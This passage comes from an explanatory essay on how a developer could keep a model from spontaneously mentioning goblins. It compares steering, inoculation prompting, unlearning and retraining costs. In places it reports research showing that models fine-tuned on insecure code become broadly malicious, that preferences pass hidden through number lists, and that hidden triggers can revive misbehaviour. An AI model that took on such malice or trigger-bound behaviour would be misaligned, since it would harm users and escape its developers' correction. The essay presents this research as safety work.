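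An advantage of steering is that a company can change its strength for each request. It could steer away from creatures only when neither the request nor the user's files mention one, which is the same check that makes a word filter workable. Steering every request would probably also weaken the model's humour and fantasy writing, because the direction for goblins is unlikely to be separate from the directions for those.

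### Asking for the habit during training

Inoculation prompting trains a model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction. This can keep the trait from spreading.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on maths answers written in Spanish, in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then trained another copy with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. Without that prompt, the new copy answered in English but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

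They suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The arithmetic of fine-tuning supports this. Training pushes up the score of each token in an example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If "goblins" has a probability of 0.1% in an answer about ovens, the push is 0.999. If a prompt that asks for goblins raises the probability to 60%, the push falls to 0.4. Much of the remaining change may also depend on the prompt, in which case it has less effect once the prompt is removed.

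The method also worked on more serious traits. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can become broadly malicious. Training them under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented this, though they still learned to write the insecure code. Tan and colleagues also found early signs that inoculation blocks the hidden transfer of preferences, such as a liking for owls passed on through lists of numbers.

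OpenAI could use this method on the examples it would otherwise filter out. It could keep a rollout that explains a database error well but mentions a goblin in the fine-tuning data, and add a system prompt that says the assistant compares everything to goblins. If the method works as it did with Spanish, the model would learn from the explanation without picking up the habit of mentioning goblins.

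### Why the Nerdy prompt did not contain the goblins

OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality under its own system prompt, yet mentions of goblins spread to answers written without that prompt. This looks like a failed inoculation, which the experiments may explain.

An inoculation prompt has to describe the trait. Tan and colleagues tried four prompts on the insecure code. The prompts that described malice or subtle errors in the code worked. A similarly worded prompt that only noted that users often ask for code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The Nerdy prompt asked for a playful mentor and didn't mention creatures, so it is closer to the prompt about users asking for code. Goblins were still surprising under the Nerdy prompt, so rewarding them changed the model more generally.

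That fits what OpenAI saw during training better than it fits the ChatGPT figures, where the increase was mostly in Nerdy answers. The word "playful" may describe goblins well enough to keep part of the habit within those answers.

The comparison is also limited because Tan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the examples are fixed, while OpenAI suspects that reinforcement learning amplified the goblins. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that asks for goblins would lead it to write many more of them, which the reward could then reinforce. OpenAI could test this with two short training runs under the old reward, one with creatures in the Nerdy prompt and one without.

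The developer would also have had to know about the goblins beforehand, because a vague prompt works less well. When Tan and colleagues tried to neutralise a hidden trigger, telling the model that it was "being finetuned to have an unusual behaviour" helped much less than describing the trigger in general terms. Inoculation is therefore more useful for keeping a known tic out of the next model than for preventing one that nobody has noticed yet.

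Inoculation can also fail. Some prompts, including "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training, still brought out the malice in the inoculated models. A goblin game's files might likewise bring out goblins in a model inoculated against them, because the files resemble the inoculation prompt. The programmer wants goblins in the game but not in its payment code.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to build a firmer boundary. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained a model with 120 billion weights on about 300 million tokens of invented documents, which described AI systems as misbehaving only in a special quarantine mode marked by a newly created token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice while telling it that it was in this mode. Outside the mode, risky advice fell from 49% to 21%, and broader misbehaviour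 fell from 41% to 17%. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German.

An ordinary inoculation prompt reduced the risky advice more than the new method did, and it needed no invented documents. The new method also gave less reliable results on models with 30 and 550 billion weights, and prompts similar to those in the fine-tuning brought some of the misbehaviour back. A developer whose model keeps mentioning goblins should therefore start with the ordinary prompt.

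### Unlearning goblins

Unlearning is training that tries to remove a piece of knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. Like filtering creature words out of the pretraining text, it is the wrong tool here because the model still has to write about goblins when someone asks. It might not stop unprompted creature words either, since a model with its knowledge of goblins removed can still call a bug an imp.

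### Does a suppressed habit come back?

Suppression probably doesn't remove a model's ability to write about the topic, so the habit could return if later training favours it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the FTPO and pink elephant results come from models tested before any further training.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the directions of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in the open model OLMo 3 7B at 17 points during pretraining. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions taken from these early versions could still steer the finished assistant after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

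After preference training, steering towards evil or sycophancy changed the answers less than before, whereas supervised fine-tuning had reduced only the effect of steering towards impoliteness. The researchers conclude that later training weakens a trait without removing it. The same may be true of a tendency to use creature metaphors, though it is much narrower than any of the four traits.

That would let the model still write about goblins when someone asks, but it would also make the habit easier to revive than in a model that never had it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long training on forbidden material, but the filter had kept most of that material out of their original training data. A developer who only weakens a habit can't expect the same resistance.

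The increase in GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI had not trained that model against creature words. Training against them late in the training process, and counting them again after every later stage, would be a sensible precaution.

### What retraining costs

Collecting the data can take more work than the training. The pink-elephant conversations took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, and testing ways to make them took another 20,000 to 30,000. Preparing data for FTPO takes less work because the sampler produces the pairs automatically.

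If a developer has to generate its own examples, a rare habit takes many answers to collect. At the hypothetical rate of 0.3%, a thousand tics would take about 333,000 answers. Xun and colleagues warn that sampling becomes impractical as a behaviour gets rarer. OpenAI can easily search its own traffic for listed words, but it would still need people or a verifier to find unlisted ones and separate out legitimate uses.

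The training itself takes little compute. Paech and colleagues changed only Gemma's last five layers and the part that scores possible next tokens, and went through the data at most once. Steering needs even less data, but to find good settings for each method, Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 training runs on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones.

Re-testing takes more work, because a change to the weights reaches every product and can affect answers unrelated to goblins. A quick test may miss the damage. After DPO on the 8,000-phrase list, Gemma's score on a standard set of maths problems fell only from 88.8% to 86.4%, but its score for long stories fell by almost half. A coding agent works through long sessions, so a developer would have to test those as well as short questions.

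Another round of training and testing might have delayed the release of GPT-5.5, whereas a line in the instructions could be added immediately.

Training can also go too far and suppress the word where it belongs. Suppose it divides the odds of "goblin" by ten everywhere. An unwanted mention with a probability of 5% drops to 0.5%, while a legitimate one with a probability of 99% drops to 91%. At 91% per mention, a story that names goblins 20 times has only about a 15% chance of keeping them all. Including training pairs in which the creature belongs should reduce this damage, but only a test with legitimate requests can show whether it did.

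Most customers can't do any of this, though outsiders can train some closed models on their own examples, with or without an inoculation prompt. Tan and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service. That service doesn't provide the activations that steering requires or the frozen copy's scores that FTPO compares against. A company that wants either has to use an open model, which may never have had a goblin problem.
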